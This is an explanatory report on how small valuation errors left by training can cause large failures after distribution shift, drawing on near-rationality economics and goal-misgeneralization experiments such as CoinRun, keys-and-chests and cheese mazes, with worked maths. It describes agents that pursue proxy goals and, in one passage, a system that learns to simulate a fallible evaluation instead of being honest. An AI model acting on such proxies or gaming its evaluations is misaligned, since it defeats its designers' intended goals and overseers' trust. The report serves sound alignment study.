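# How small value errors tolerated in training can become large failures after distribution shift

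## What the argument claims and the terms it needs

In machine learning, an agent is a program that chooses actions, and training is the process that adjusts the program until its choices score well. Training seldom gets an agent's values exactly right. The agent may put a little weight on something that was useful only as a means to an end. As long as pursuing the means also serves the end, this error barely lowers the agent's score, so training does little to remove it. The same error may cause large failures when the agent later works with more at stake, over longer periods, or with more options.

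Saving is an everyday example: money is worth having for what it buys, yet many people hold on to money they will never spend. Umpierrez (2025), in *Retirees Choose Saving, Not Spending, in Retirement*, reports research in which retirees spent 80% of their lifetime income (pensions and the like) but only about half of their other savings. Some of that money still has a purpose. French and colleagues (2023), in *Why Do Retired Households Draw Down Their Wealth So Slowly*, find considerable evidence that people keep wealth for emergencies and to leave to heirs. According to the TIAA Institute's *Asset Decumulation in Retirement* (2025), those two motives alone do not easily explain how much many retirees keep, but savings data cannot show what the rest is for.

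Christopher Hsee and colleagues removed such motives in the laboratory for their paper *Overearning*, which Chicago Booth Review's *Why You're Working Too Hard* (2013) describes. Participants listened to pleasant music and could interrupt it with an unpleasant noise to earn chocolates. They knew in advance that they would forfeit any chocolates they did not eat. Those who had to hear the noise 20 times to earn each chocolate earned 10.7 on average and ate 4.3. Hsee claims only that people might do the same outside the laboratory.

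John Stuart Mill had already offered a mechanism in *Utilitarianism* (1863). He argued that money is originally no more desirable than a heap of pebbles, but people come to want it for itself because they associate it with what it buys, until "the desire to possess it is often stronger than the desire to use it". In this report's terms, money begins with only instrumental value (worth as a means to something else) and acquires terminal value (worth as an end). A stale instrumental drive is a tendency to keep pursuing a means after it has stopped serving the end that made it useful.

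### Reward, value and regret

Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning in which an agent learns from numerical rewards. Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, illustrate it with a mouse that searches mazes for cheese. Suppose the mouse receives a reward of 1 on reaching the cheese and 0 on every other move. Its policy is the rule that gives, for each situation, the probability of each action. Its return is the sum of its rewards, with later rewards counting for less:

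return = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

Here r₀ is the reward from the first move, and the discount factor γ is between 0 and 1. With γ = 0.9, reaching the cheese on the third move gives a return of 0.81, and reaching it on the fifth gives about 0.66.

The value of a situation is the return the agent can expect from there onwards. A square next to the cheese gives no reward but has high value, because the cheese is one move away. This difference between reward and value is the mathematical counterpart of the difference between ends and means. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2025) bases its analysis on it.

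Regret is the gap between the return a policy earns and the best return available in the same situation. If the shortest route to the cheese takes three moves, a mouse that takes five has a regret of about 0.15, and a mouse that never reaches the cheese has a regret of 0.81.

If the cheese is in the top-left corner of almost every training maze, "go to the corner" is a proxy goal, meaning it recommends nearly the same behaviour as the intended goal in training but not everywhere. A maze with the cheese somewhere else is a distinguishing situation, because a mouse that pursues the proxy there does worse by the intended goal. A distribution shift is a change between the situations an agent trained on and those it meets later. Abdel Sadek and colleagues consider a shift dangerous when distinguishing situations are rare in training but common afterwards.

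Agents can also differ in how they arrive at a value. They can work out the consequences of each action afresh, using a model of the environment, or look up a cached value, which is a stored estimate of how good something is, built up from past experience. *Theory-based Habit Modeling for Enhancing Behavior Prediction* (2021) describes one account of habit in which people, after many repetitions, rely on cached values because they are simple and quick to use. A devaluation test distinguishes the two methods. An experimenter makes a formerly useful thing useless and watches whether the subject still pursues it. An animal that works out consequences should stop, but one acting from habit should carry on because, as *Predictive representations* (2024) explains, the action's stored value has not changed. Psychologists dispute whether habits store values at all. On the rival view, a habit is a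 direct link from a context to a behaviour, so a stale drive could persist without any valuation.

V is what the designer wants maximized, and all losses are measured in V. W is something the designer does not value in itself, such as being in the corner. An agent with a valuation error maximizes V + δW, where δ is a small weight. This formula describes the agent's overall pattern of choices, and the agent need not represent the sum internally.

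### Three errors that can look alike

A person who saves for too long may have misjudged how much she will need. Her mistake is about means rather than aims, so better information or a moment's thought should help. Hsee's second experiment points to an error of this kind. Participants earned jokes and had to read all of them within three minutes, which made about 6.6 jokes the ideal number. Those who started straight away earned 11.3. When the experimenters first asked participants how many jokes they wanted, they earned 6.9 and reported being happier. The question removed nearly all of the excess, which would be surprising if people had come to want the jokes as possessions.

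Mill's lover of money, by contrast, knows the facts about her future spending and wants the money anyway, because the means has become an end. V + δW represents this error, which a better understanding of the world does not correct. Ngo, Chan and Mindermann (2022), in *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective*, illustrate this with an agent that plans using two learned models, one of how the world changes and one of what is rewarding. If the reward model is biased, improving the world model can make matters worse, because the agent then plans more competently towards the wrong goal.

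An artificial agent's reward may also be at fault. Marklund and colleagues imagine an assistant that learns Alice's tastes from her choices. Alice picks vegetables over ice cream, but she may enjoy them or may dislike them and eat them for her health. If she dislikes them, an assistant that takes her choice as a sign of enjoyment will cook more vegetables when it should look for a healthier ice cream. Common methods of learning rewards from human choices are prone to this confusion because people choose with future benefits in mind. Designers who write rewards by hand often introduce it themselves by rewarding useful steps to speed up learning. Marklund and colleagues construct an environment in which even slight confusion of this kind can be ruinous.

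*Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) distinguishes three objectives: the ideal objective that the designers have in mind, the design objective that they actually use in training, and the revealed objective that best describes what the system does. Alice's assistant goes wrong because the design objective differs from the ideal one. An agent that turns a means into an end under a correct reward goes wrong because its revealed objective differs from the design objective. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2022) gives a practical way to tell these failures apart. A misbehaving agent still scores well on its reward if the reward is faulty, but scores badly if the reward is right and the agent has the wrong goal.

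No such check distinguishes a wrong estimate from a means that has become an end. An agent that never recalculates will act the same way in both cases. The difference appears only when the agent learns that the means is no longer useful and can work out what that implies.

### The five premises

The argument runs as follows.

1. Training leaves a small valuation error, so the agent maximizes V + δW with δ not quite zero.
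2. In the situations that training covers, the error costs very little V.
3. Cheap errors meet little correction, so this one survives.
4. Deployment, the agent's use after training, brings larger stakes, longer horizons (the span of time over which the agent acts) or a larger set of options, and there the same error costs far more.
5. Nothing corrects the error in time: the agent does not revise it, and neither further training nor a human overseer removes it before the damage is done.

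The conclusion that a small error tolerated in training leads to a large loss afterwards needs all five premises. If the first fails, there is no error, and if the second or third fails, training removes it. If the fourth fails, the error does no more harm than it did in training, and if the fifth fails, the loss occurs but is brief. An argument with this many steps can be weaker than any single step suggests. If the five premises were independent and each had an 80% chance of being true, the conclusion would have about a 33% chance. They are not independent, since an error would escape correction largely because it does little harm in training, so the figure only illustrates why long arguments call for caution.

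In support of the first premise, Ngo and colleagues note that many real tasks require an agent to acquire resources, so training could consistently reinforce acquisition as a goal. Langosco and colleagues add that a proxy often gives more frequent feedback than the intended goal and is easier to learn. They also cite Singh and colleagues (2010), who observed that agents with limited experience or computation often earn more of the true reward when they train on a proxy. The misplaced weight may therefore help the agent during training, which is more than the second premise requires.

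The second premise has a long history in economics, where behaviour that is only slightly worse than optimal for the person choosing is called near-rationality. It differs from the third premise because an error that loses little reward can still disappear if weak pressure acts on it for long enough. Whether the error persists depends on whether training exerts any pressure on it at all. In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young (2026) trained 96 small maze agents to seek one coloured shape and then another, for three million steps each. When later offered pairs of objects, the agents still favoured features of the first goal, even features that the second goal lacked. The second stage contained only the new goal object, so an agent lost no reward by continuing to value the old one. The result is good evidence that untested values persist,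 at least in small networks, but it provides little evidence about values that have begun to reduce an agent's reward.

An agent can itself cause the change in circumstances. In a game that Shah and colleagues built, agents destroyed the monsters that had made shields worth collecting, but an agent trained on short games kept collecting shields afterwards.

Another of their games shows why the fifth premise includes the words "in time". The agent earns reward by chopping trees, which grow back faster when more of them are standing. It learns continuously, with no separate deployment. As its skill improved, it cut down every tree in most copies of the environment. It then earned almost no reward for a long time before it corrected this by learning to chop sustainably. When Shah and colleagues set the minimum regrowth rate to zero, the agent drove the trees extinct, and no later learning could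 bring them back.

No single work appears to state all five premises together, so the argument combines work from several fields. The reasoning about mistakes that do little harm comes from economics. Machine learning provides the theory and experiments on what training fails to remove and what happens after a shift. Research on habits and on how people revise their choices bears on whether the errors get corrected. Citing a work for one premise does not imply that its author accepts the conclusion.

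### Two definitions of goal misgeneralization

Machine-learning researchers call it goal misgeneralization when a system competently pursues the wrong goal after correct training. Two papers from 2022 define the term differently.

Langosco and colleagues say goal misgeneralization occurs when a reinforcement-learning agent in a changed environment earns low reward because it "continues to act capably yet appears to optimize a different reward". In their most relevant example, an agent kept gathering keys when there were too few chests left to open. To make "capably" precise, they compare the probability of the agent's path, τ, if it came from an agent pursuing some reward, p_agt(τ), with its probability if it came from a device following fixed rules, p_dev(τ). A policy misgeneralizes its goal if its test reward is low and, on average, p_agt(τ) > p_dev(τ). In a small grid world, this method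 gave the agent explanation a probability of 0.9999 for a policy that walked to the goal's old location, and 0.07 for one that got stuck when its starting point moved. They concede that the calculation quickly becomes intractable in large environments.

Shah and colleagues drop the restriction to reinforcement learning, so their definition also covers, for instance, a language model that picks up a task from a few examples in its prompt. They add the condition that the system must be capable of achieving the intended goal in the new situation, while its behaviour there fits some other goal. They provisionally define a system as capable of a task if it would need only a little tuning to do the task well, compared with learning it from scratch.

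The added condition matters in borderline cases. Langosco and colleagues describe an agent that trained with a coin always in the same place. The agent might not recognize the coin anywhere else, so it runs skilfully to the wrong spot. This meets their definition, but it meets Shah and colleagues' definition only if brief tuning would get the agent to fetch the coin. Otherwise, the failure is one of capability. Later writers tend not to make this distinction. Brown and Young cite both papers for a single concept, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) uses a looser one, in which a model draws incorrect general lessons from its training data.

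Neither 2022 definition requires the system to represent its goal internally, so both can apply to a formula like V + δW, which describes only behaviour. However, both require the system to fail. If an agent still has a small δ in deployment but earns close to the best available return, its test reward is not low and its behaviour still fits the intended goal. A valuation error therefore becomes goal misgeneralization only if the fourth premise holds and the error starts to reduce the return substantially.

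## Why a small valuation error costs little near an optimum

Suppose a delivery robot chooses how many litres of fuel, x, to take on before a trip. Too little fuel may strand it and too much weighs it down, so the value of the trip to its designer is

V = 100 − (x − 10)²

The best choice is 10 litres. Training has left the robot valuing fuel slightly for its own sake, so W = x and the robot maximizes V + δx. The derivative is −2(x − 10) + δ, which equals zero at x = 10 + δ/2. The robot therefore takes δ/2 litres too many, and V falls by δ²/4.

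| Weight δ | Fuel taken (litres) | Loss of V | Slope of the loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 10.05 | 0.0025 | 0.05 |
| 0.2 | 10.1 | 0.01 | 0.1 |
| 0.4 | 10.2 | 0.04 | 0.2 |
| 2 | 11 | 1 | 1 |

Doubling δ doubles the excess fuel but quadruples the loss. The loss is second-order, meaning it is proportional to the square of the error. It is small because V is flat at its peak, so the first extra drop of fuel barely lowers V, while it adds to W at the full rate.

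### The general result

The same reasoning works when the agent chooses many quantities at once, so that x is a list of numbers. It requires V to be smooth and to have its peak inside the range of available choices rather than at the edge.

1. At the peak, V has no slope in any direction. A small step d away from it lowers V by about ½dᵀAd. The curvature matrix A records how sharply V bends downwards in each direction (it is minus the Hessian, the matrix of V's second derivatives).
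2. The same step raises W by about ∇Wᵀd, where ∇W is the slope of W in each direction.
3. The agent picks the step that maximizes δ∇Wᵀd − ½dᵀAd. Setting the derivative to zero gives d = δA⁻¹∇W.
4. Putting this step back into the expression for the fall in V gives a loss of ½δ²∇WᵀA⁻¹∇W.

For the robot, A is 2 and ∇W is 1, which gives δ²/4 again. The formula is exact in this case because V is quadratic and W is linear. For other shapes of V and W, it is an approximation that improves as δ shrinks.

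Because the loss depends on the inverse of A, the same error causes a smaller loss when the peak is sharper. If V were 100 − 10(x − 10)², each deviation would reduce V by ten times as much, but a robot with δ = 0.2 would take only 0.01 litres too many and lose 0.001. If V were 100 − 0.1(x − 10)², the same robot would take an extra litre and lose 0.1. The errors that cause the largest losses are therefore those that favour directions in which V curves only slightly.

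Economists derive results like this from the envelope theorem. When a choice is already optimal, changing it slightly has no first-order effect on the value obtained. Here, the theorem implies that as δ rises, V falls at δ times the rate at which W rises. The agent gives up at most δ units of V for one more unit of W, which is almost nothing when δ is close to zero.

### How the pressure to correct the error fades

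The last column of the table shows how much V the robot would gain per unit reduction in δ. Many training methods make adjustments in proportion to this slope. If such a method could adjust δ directly, its correction would shrink toward zero in proportion to δ. The correction at δ = 0.2 would be half as strong as at δ = 0.4, and the correction at δ = 0.002 would be a hundredth as strong as at δ = 0.2.

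Corrections proportional to δ still remove the same fraction of the error each time, so the error persists through long training only if something pushes the other way. Suppose that liking fuel helps the robot to learn, and so creates a steady push of 0.01 towards a higher δ. The push and the corrections balance at δ = 0.02, where further training leaves the error unchanged. The robot then loses only 0.0001 per trip, so the error that a push of this size maintains hardly matters in training.

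Chance variation also hides small losses. Suppose the value of a trip varies randomly with a standard deviation of 1. To measure the loss of 0.01 at δ = 0.2 with a standard error no larger than the loss itself, an experimenter would need about 20,000 trips by the flawed robot and 20,000 by a perfect one. At δ = 0.1, each robot would need to make 320,000 trips. A method that estimates the slope does better, because the number of trips it needs only quadruples when δ halves. However, a real neural network has no single parameter that sets δ, and the connections that produce a liking for fuel may also serve useful purposes. These calculations therefore describe how strongly training pushes against the error, rather than how quickly it would remove it.

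### Near-rationality in economics

Economists used the same mathematics to explain why firms respond sluggishly to changes in demand. George Akerlof and Janet Yellen (1985) called behaviour near-rational if the loss from not choosing the best response to a shock is only second-order in the size of the shock. They showed that if some firms follow near-rational rules of thumb, changes in the money supply can have first-order effects on the economy, as Jones and Stock (1987) recount in *Demand Disturbances and Aggregate Fluctuations*.

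Jones and Stock show the same effect in competitive markets. Their near-rational firm hires whenever demand rises, without checking whether the extra workers are worth their wages. Near the best level of hiring, the extra workers bring in almost as much as they cost, so the firm's loss of profit is proportional to the square of its hiring error. If a firm's output is the square root of its workforce, hiring 5% too many workers reduces its profit by about 0.06%, and hiring 10% too many reduces it by about 0.24%. In the second case, output is almost 5% higher, so a mistake the firm would barely notice has a sizeable effect on the economy.

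They also define a policy as stochastically near-rational if its average loss over time is second-order in the typical size of the shocks. This is a closer parallel to training, which also averages an agent's results over many situations. The near-rational firm wants only profit but doesn't fully maximize it, whereas the agent that maximizes V + δW also wants W. The loss still has the same form, because both end up close to a maximum but not at it.

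In *Small Menu Costs and Large Business Cycles*, Mankiw (1985) adds a reason why a firm might knowingly leave such a mistake in place. Changing a price has costs, such as printing new catalogues and informing sales staff. If these menu costs exceed the extra profit from a better price, the firm is better off keeping the old one. Similarly, a person may stick with an old choice when reconsidering it takes effort.

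### Losses to people outside the training score

Mankiw's main point is that a pricing error that costs the firm little can cost society a great deal. His firm is a monopoly that sets its price before it knows the level of demand. Suppose each unit costs $1 to make, and a 1% rise in price reduces sales by about 2%. The most profitable price is $2. If overall spending and costs then fall by 1% and the firm doesn't change its price, the price is about 1% too high, which is equivalent to charging $2.02 before the fall. The firm loses 0.01% of its profit, while total surplus, which is the firm's profit plus the value customers get beyond what they pay, falls by 0.67%.

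In money terms, society loses about 200 times as much as the firm, which matches the "over two hundred" that Mankiw reports for this case. When customers are more sensitive to price, so that a 1% rise reduces sales by about 10%, he finds a ratio of 23. The ratio also falls as the shock grows. If spending falls by 2% instead of 1%, the firm's loss quadruples but society's only doubles. The original price maximized profit but was already too high for customers, so every further increase hurts them in proportion to its size.

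These economists were not writing about machine learning, but their point also applies when a training score leaves out effects on other people. Suppose the robot's score is S = 100 − (x − 10)², and every litre it takes leaves others 2 units worse off. The designer cares about those people too, so V = S − 2x. A robot with δ = 0.2 takes 0.1 litres more than the amount that maximizes S. Its score falls by 0.01, while others lose 0.2. With δ = 0.02, the score falls by 0.0001 and others lose 0.02, which is 200 times the fall in the score. Training would do very little to correct an error that mostly harms people whose losses the score leaves out.

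However, most of the harm in this example comes from the score. V peaks at 9 litres, so even a robot with no valuation error takes one litre too many and loses 1 unit of V. The liking for fuel adds only 0.21 to that loss. In Shah and colleagues' terms, the design objective already differs from the ideal one. The direction of the error also matters, because a robot with an equally slight dislike of fuel would leave other people better off.

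In *Are Prices Too Sticky?*, Ball and Romer (1987) criticize Mankiw's treatment of the direction of demand changes. Unchanged prices harm society when demand falls but benefit it when demand rises, and over many shocks these first-order effects average to zero. The remaining loss is second-order for both society and the firm. In their model, the ratio of social to private loss can be arbitrarily large, but it is only 1.4 with parameters they consider plausible and 72 under extreme assumptions.

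A fixed valuation error pushes the agent the same way every time, so it averages out less easily. Its first-order effects on other people cancel only if those people gain in some situations and lose in others. Whether an omitted effect makes a trivial error serious therefore depends on the particular effect, and the large ratios in Mankiw's paper don't indicate how large that effect will be.

### Choices between separate actions

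Many agents choose from a short list of actions, such as turning left or right, and cannot move slightly away from the best one. Suppose action A is worth 10 in V and action B is worth 9.9, but B brings one more unit of W. An agent with δ below 0.1 still picks A and loses nothing. Once δ passes 0.1, the agent switches to B and loses 0.1, however large δ becomes. This is a first-order failure in the looser sense that the loss jumps when the error passes a threshold. Away from the threshold, the slope of the loss is zero, so a method that relied on that slope alone would have no signal to correct δ.

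The action gap is the difference in value between the best action and the alternative. *Action-Gap Phenomenon in Reinforcement Learning* (Farahmand, 2011) uses it to explain why agents often perform almost perfectly despite poor value estimates. If each estimate is wrong by less than half the gap, the agent still chooses the better action. The limit is half the gap because one estimate might be too low and the other too high. In the example above, only B's value is wrong, so the error can grow to the full gap before the choice changes. *Classification-based Approximate Policy Iteration* (2014) explains that a smaller gap makes a mistake more likely but reduces the value lost by making it.

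These jumps add up to a smooth curve over many situations. Suppose the gaps in value between the two actions are spread evenly between 0 and 1, and a valuation error adds 0.02 to the apparent value of the worse action in every situation. The agent then chooses wrongly in the 2% of situations where the gap is below 0.02, and loses an average of 0.01 each time, so its average loss over all situations is 0.0002. If the error adds 0.04 instead, the agent makes twice as many mistakes and each is twice as bad on average, so the loss quadruples to 0.0008. The average loss therefore grows with the square of the error, as before.

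Farahmand proved a general version. Suppose the share of situations with a gap between 0 and t is at most proportional to t^ζ, where a higher ζ means fewer near-ties. The average loss is then at most a constant times

(largest error in value)^(1 + ζ)

Evenly spread gaps correspond to ζ = 1, which makes the bound proportional to the square of the error. Without any assumption about the gaps, ζ is 0 and the bound is only proportional to the error itself. In a simulated walk along a chain of 500 positions, the loss shrank roughly as the error to the power 1.85. Kolomeytsev (2026), in *A Convergence Framework for Deep V-Learning*, derived a similar bound for a different learning method and constructed a case where the exponent cannot be improved. He also showed that a lasting error in the scores an agent uses to compare actions can cause a permanent loss.

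Farahmand's proof covers only two actions, and its constant can be infinite. The constant compares the situations any policy might lead to with those the best policy visits. If a wrong choice can take an agent somewhere the best policy never goes, the theorem gives no guarantee, which is a serious gap for an argument about distribution shift.

A simpler limit on the loss needs no assumption about gaps or smoothness. An agent that maximizes V + δW accepts a lower V only if δ times the extra W it obtains is at least as large as the V it loses, so the loss cannot exceed that product. If training situations never offer much extra W and δ is small, the loss stays small there. A new option that offers much more W raises the limit, so the loss can then be much larger.

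Action gaps help little when the available actions form a continuous range. *Taming "data-hungry" reinforcement learning?* (2024) explains that there are then always other actions almost as good as the best one, so no gap separates them. The analysis of smooth peaks applies instead.

### Agents that choose partly at random

Some training methods reward an agent for varying its choices. The agent maximizes expected value plus a temperature τ times its entropy, which measures how evenly it spreads probability over the available actions. The best policy under this objective gives each action a probability proportional to exp(V/τ), so at a low temperature the agent nearly always chooses the best action. A valuation error δW makes the probabilities proportional to exp((V + δW)/τ) instead.

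A small error then shifts the probabilities slightly and causes no jump. *Fast Rates for Offline Q-Learning with KL Regularization* (2026) contains the formulas needed to find the loss. The work uses a penalty for departing from a reference policy, and an entropy bonus is the special case in which the reference policy chooses all actions equally often. At a single decision, the loss is τ times the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far the agent's probabilities are from the best ones. For a small error, this divergence is about half the variance of δW/τ. Multiplying by τ gives

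loss ≈ δ²Var(W)/(2τ)

Here Var(W) is the variance of W over the actions the agent might take. If two actions are equally good but one has W = 1 and the other W = 0, the variance is 0.25. At τ = 1 and δ = 0.2, the agent picks the first action 55% of the time instead of 50%, and it loses 0.005.

The formula is accurate only when δ times the differences in W is small compared with τ. In the same example with τ = 0.1, it predicts a loss of 0.05, but the actual loss is about 0.033. *Sharp Sample Complexity of KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning* (2026) shows a related change from quadratic to linear growth for a learner that must choose between two actions without knowing which of two possible environments it is in. A different action is better in each environment. The learner's losses in the two environments add up to at least 2τ log cosh(Δ/(2τ)), where Δ is the difference in value between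 the actions. This bound is about Δ²/(4τ) when Δ is small compared with τ, but it grows in proportion to Δ when Δ is large.

The quadratic formula also treats the entropy bonus as part of the intended goal. If the designer cares only about V, the expected value changes by about δCov(V, W)/τ, where Cov(V, W) is positive if actions with more W also tend to have more V. This change is first-order because an agent that sometimes picks worse actions is not at the peak of V. When W rises with V, as a proxy usually does in training, a small liking for W improves the agent's choices. When the two conflict, the designer loses V in proportion to δ. The loss in the training objective would still be only second-order, because a higher entropy bonus offsets the first-order fall in V.

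### Errors in the agent's model of the world

The quadratic result can fail abruptly in linear-quadratic control, where a controller tries to keep a system near a target with little effort. The system responds linearly to each correction, and the cost is quadratic in both the deviation and the effort. *Certainty Equivalence is Efficient for Linear Quadratic Control* (Mania, Tu and Recht, 2019) studies a controller that estimates how the system behaves and then treats the estimate as exact. If the estimate is wrong by at most ε, and ε is small enough, the extra cost is at most a constant times ε². The constant grows as the system gets closer to instability. A more cautious controller from earlier work can tolerate larger errors, but the guaranteed bound on its extra cost is proportional to ε.

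A simple system shows why a threshold exists. Suppose the deviation doubles at every step unless the controller corrects it, random disturbances have variance 1, and the loss at each step is the square of the deviation plus the square of the correction. The best controller has an average loss of 4.24.

| Growth factor the controller assumes (true value 2) | Extra average cost |
|---|---|
| 1.9 | 0.08 |
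| 1.8 | 0.38 |
| 1.6 | 2.78 |
| 1.41 or less | Unlimited |

At first, doubling the error multiplies the extra cost by four to five, close to the quadratic rule. The next doubling multiplies it by seven. Once the assumed factor is about 1.41 or less, the controller's corrections are too weak to contain the deviation, which grows without limit.

Mania and colleagues assume that the controller is given the designer's costs, so their theorem covers errors in its model of the world but not errors in its values. This distinction matters in the example. Suppose the controller correctly models the deviation as doubling but weights effort more heavily than the designer does. However large that weight is, the controller still keeps the system stable, because letting the deviation grow would eventually require even more effort. Its average cost never rises above 4.33, about 2% more than the best possible.

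## How rarely tested errors survive training

The delivery robot with a slight liking for fuel loses a little on every trip. An error can also have a low average loss if it does a lot of harm but only in a few training situations. Suppose a mouse trains in 10,000 mazes and always runs to the top-left corner, but the cheese is elsewhere in 10 of them. If the best return is about 1 in every maze and the mouse gets nothing in those 10, its average loss is about 0.001. The robot loses the same amount per trip when δ is about 0.06.

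The robot's loss is this low only because its liking for fuel is weak. But the mouse may value the corner far more than the cheese. Whenever the cheese is in the corner, the shortest route to one is also the shortest route to the other, so an agent that maximizes V + δW makes the same moves whatever the size of δ. Training in such mazes therefore doesn't keep δ small. When an error is rarely tested, the argument's second premise, that the error does little harm in training, can hold even if the error is large.

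Near a smooth peak, the pressure to correct an error fades as the error shrinks, whereas in the mouse's case it fades as mazes with the cheese elsewhere become rarer. Each such maze may still push hard against the error, but if they become half as common, the average push halves too.

### A model of rare tests

Abdel Sadek and colleagues model rare testing formally. They call a situation non-distinguishing if every policy that is best for the proxy goal is also best for the intended goal. A situation is C-distinguishing if at least one policy that is best for the proxy goal falls more than C short of the best return on the intended goal. In training, a share α of situations are C-distinguishing and the rest are non-distinguishing. In deployment, the C-distinguishing share rises to β.

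The words "at least one" matter because a proxy may not determine all of an agent's behaviour. A mouse that wants to reach the corner can stay there afterwards or go on to look for the cheese. Both choices satisfy the proxy equally well, but only the mouse that stays fails. The model also leaves out situations in which following the proxy always loses a little value but never more than C, so it does not cover errors like the robot's.

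Training rarely finds the very best policy. The model assumes only that it finds some policy whose average return is within ε of the best, where ε is the optimization tolerance and returns run from 0 to 1. The first theorem is then:

If α ≤ ε, some policy has an average return within ε of the best in training, but in deployment it is optimal for the proxy and falls more than βC short of the best return.

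The proof constructs such a policy.

1. In every situation, the policy does what is best for the proxy. Where the situation is C-distinguishing, it follows one of the proxy's best policies that loses more than C.
2. In training, it loses nothing in the non-distinguishing situations. It loses at most 1 in each of the others, so its average loss is at most α, which is no more than ε.
3. In deployment, it loses more than C in a share β of situations, so its average loss is more than βC.

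With α = 0.001, ε = 0.01, β = 0.9 and C = 0.5, the policy loses at most 0.001 in training and more than 0.45 in deployment.

Raising α above ε gives only partial protection. If ε is 0.01 and α is 0.1, an agent can still fail completely in a tenth of the distinguishing situations and stay within the tolerance. If deployment consisted mainly of that tenth, the agent would fail most of the time.

The theorem shows that a bad policy exists among those that training might find, but it doesn't give the probability of finding it. A mouse that always goes to the cheese is also within ε of the best return. The policy that training finds depends on the learning method's inductive bias, its tendency to settle on one solution over another that scores about as well. Abdel Sadek and colleagues deliberately leave this bias out of the theory. A lemma in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026)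 has the same limitation. It shows that an agent may learn the wrong goal if its training environment is ambiguous between two goals. For example, if people reward a system according to a fallible evaluation procedure, the system may learn to simulate the procedure instead of being honest, even if the procedure made no mistakes during training.

The model fills one gap in earlier work. *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026) points out that Langosco and colleagues formally defined goal-directed behaviour but not the "low reward" that their definition of goal misgeneralization also requires. The quantity βC measures the shortfall, although someone still has to choose C.

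### Keys, coins and cheese

Langosco and colleagues were the first to show experimentally that trained agents sometimes learn such policies. They modified arcade-style games with randomly generated levels and usually trained their agents for 200 million steps on 100,000 levels, with a correct reward throughout.

Their keys-and-chests game comes closest to showing a stale instrumental drive. The agent moves through a maze, collecting keys and opening chests. Opening a chest uses up one key and earns a reward, while collecting keys earns nothing. The training mazes had twice as many chests as keys, so every key could open a chest, but the test mazes had twice as many keys as chests. In the test mazes, the agent went out of its way to collect all the keys before opening the last chest, although it needed only half of them. Occasionally it spent the rest of the episode trying to collect the keys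 already in its inventory, which the game displays in a corner of the screen, and left chests unopened.

Collecting surplus keys did little harm in itself, because the agent lost only time. With a discount factor of 0.999, a detour of 50 moves lowers the value of the last chest by about 5%. Chasing the inventory did more harm, since the agent never opened the remaining chests. Average return was much lower in the test mazes than in training, but this gap measures the harm from the agent's preference for keys only if the agent could open as many chests in the test mazes as in training.

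The failure was larger but easy to remedy in CoinRun, a platform game in which the agent earns 10 points for reaching a coin. In training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level. When Langosco and colleagues moved it to random places, the agent generally ignored it and ran to the end. Placing the coin at random in just 2% of the training levels greatly reduced this failure, and a larger share reduced it further. Even agents trained only with the coin at the end missed it somewhat less often than they would have missed an invisible coin, so they may not have been completely indifferent to it.

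Agents in a maze game needed much more variation in training. Langosco and colleagues trained them with the cheese at random places within a region around the upper-right corner. The agents did better as the region grew, but they relied on the corner until it was quite large. One possible reason is that a small region often separates the cheese from the corner, but only by a short distance, so a mouse that runs to the corner still ends up close to the cheese. Abdel Sadek and colleagues later made the separation rare as well as short, by moving the cheese in only some mazes and only within a region around the corner. Ordinary training then did poorly whatever the size of the region.

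### Where ordinary training fails

Langosco and colleagues tried no share of random coins between 0 and 2%. To find out how rare a test can be before training fails, Abdel Sadek and colleagues built three maze games on a 13-by-13 grid. They varied α from 0.00001 to 0.1, with 0 and 1 for comparison, and then tested the agents only in mazes meant to distinguish the two goals.

| Game | Usual training mazes | Distinguishing mazes | Share that ordinary training needed |
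|---|---|---|---|
| Cheese in the corner | Cheese in the top-left corner | Cheese anywhere | About 10% |
| Keys and chests | 3 keys, 10 chests | 10 keys, 3 chests | About 10% |
| Cheese on a dish | Cheese and dish together | Cheese and dish in separate places | About 1% |

Ordinary training here means domain randomization, which draws mazes at random from a fixed mix. Agents that failed the test still did well in the usual mazes and pursued the proxy in the others, so they had kept their skills. In keys and chests, a misplaced goal showed up in the number of keys the agent carried. Three chests need only three keys, so an agent that carries more probably puts too much weight on collecting them.

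With the paper's settings, an agent in the corner game sees about 1.6 million mazes during training. At α = 1%, roughly 15,000 of them have the cheese away from the corner, yet the agent still learned to go to the corner. Each round of training drew 256 mazes, and only two or three had the cheese elsewhere. An agent that got nothing in those mazes would lose about 1% of its possible return.

In the dish game, agents trained at α = 0.1% gradually stopped misgeneralizing when training continued past 200 million steps. This fits the theorem, because more training should bring the agent closer to the best return and so reduce ε. Longer training helped less at lower values of α. Even 1.5 billion steps of ordinary training did not match what most of the alternative methods described below achieved in 200 million.

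The dish game also shows that robustness depends heavily on inductive bias. The agent's input consists of several grids, each marking the position of one kind of object. Abdel Sadek and colleagues showed the cheese in one grid and repeated the dish in six, which made the dish easier to learn about. When they showed the dish in only one grid, ordinary training was fairly robust even at small values of α. Repeating the dish changed neither the rewards nor the share of distinguishing mazes, so the theorem does not predict the difference. A figure such as 1% or 10% therefore applies only to a particular game and network.

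### Training against the worst case

Training can use an objective called minimax expected regret, which aims for low regret in the worst case instead of a high average return. A second program, the adversary, searches for the mix of situations in which the agent has the most regret, and the agent trains to reduce its regret there. For example, if a mouse trained to find cheese runs to the corner, the adversary can put the cheese elsewhere until the mouse learns to follow it.

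The second theorem of Abdel Sadek and colleagues shows that if a policy's worst-case regret is within ε of the lowest achievable, its average return in deployment is within ε of the best possible. This holds for any deployment mix of situations that the adversary could have chosen, regardless of α. The proof uses the model's assumption that the agent can observe which situation it is in. Some policy therefore acts optimally in every situation and has zero regret. A policy whose worst-case regret is within ε of that minimum has a regret of at most ε under every mix, including the one in deployment. Conversely, a policy whose return is within ε of the best under every mix must have a worst-case regret within ε of the minimum.

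In the earlier numerical example, ordinary training allowed a deployment loss of more than 0.45, whereas this theorem limits the loss to 0.01. But this comparison makes the worst-case method look better than it is, because getting within 0.01 of the best in every situation is much harder than doing so on average.

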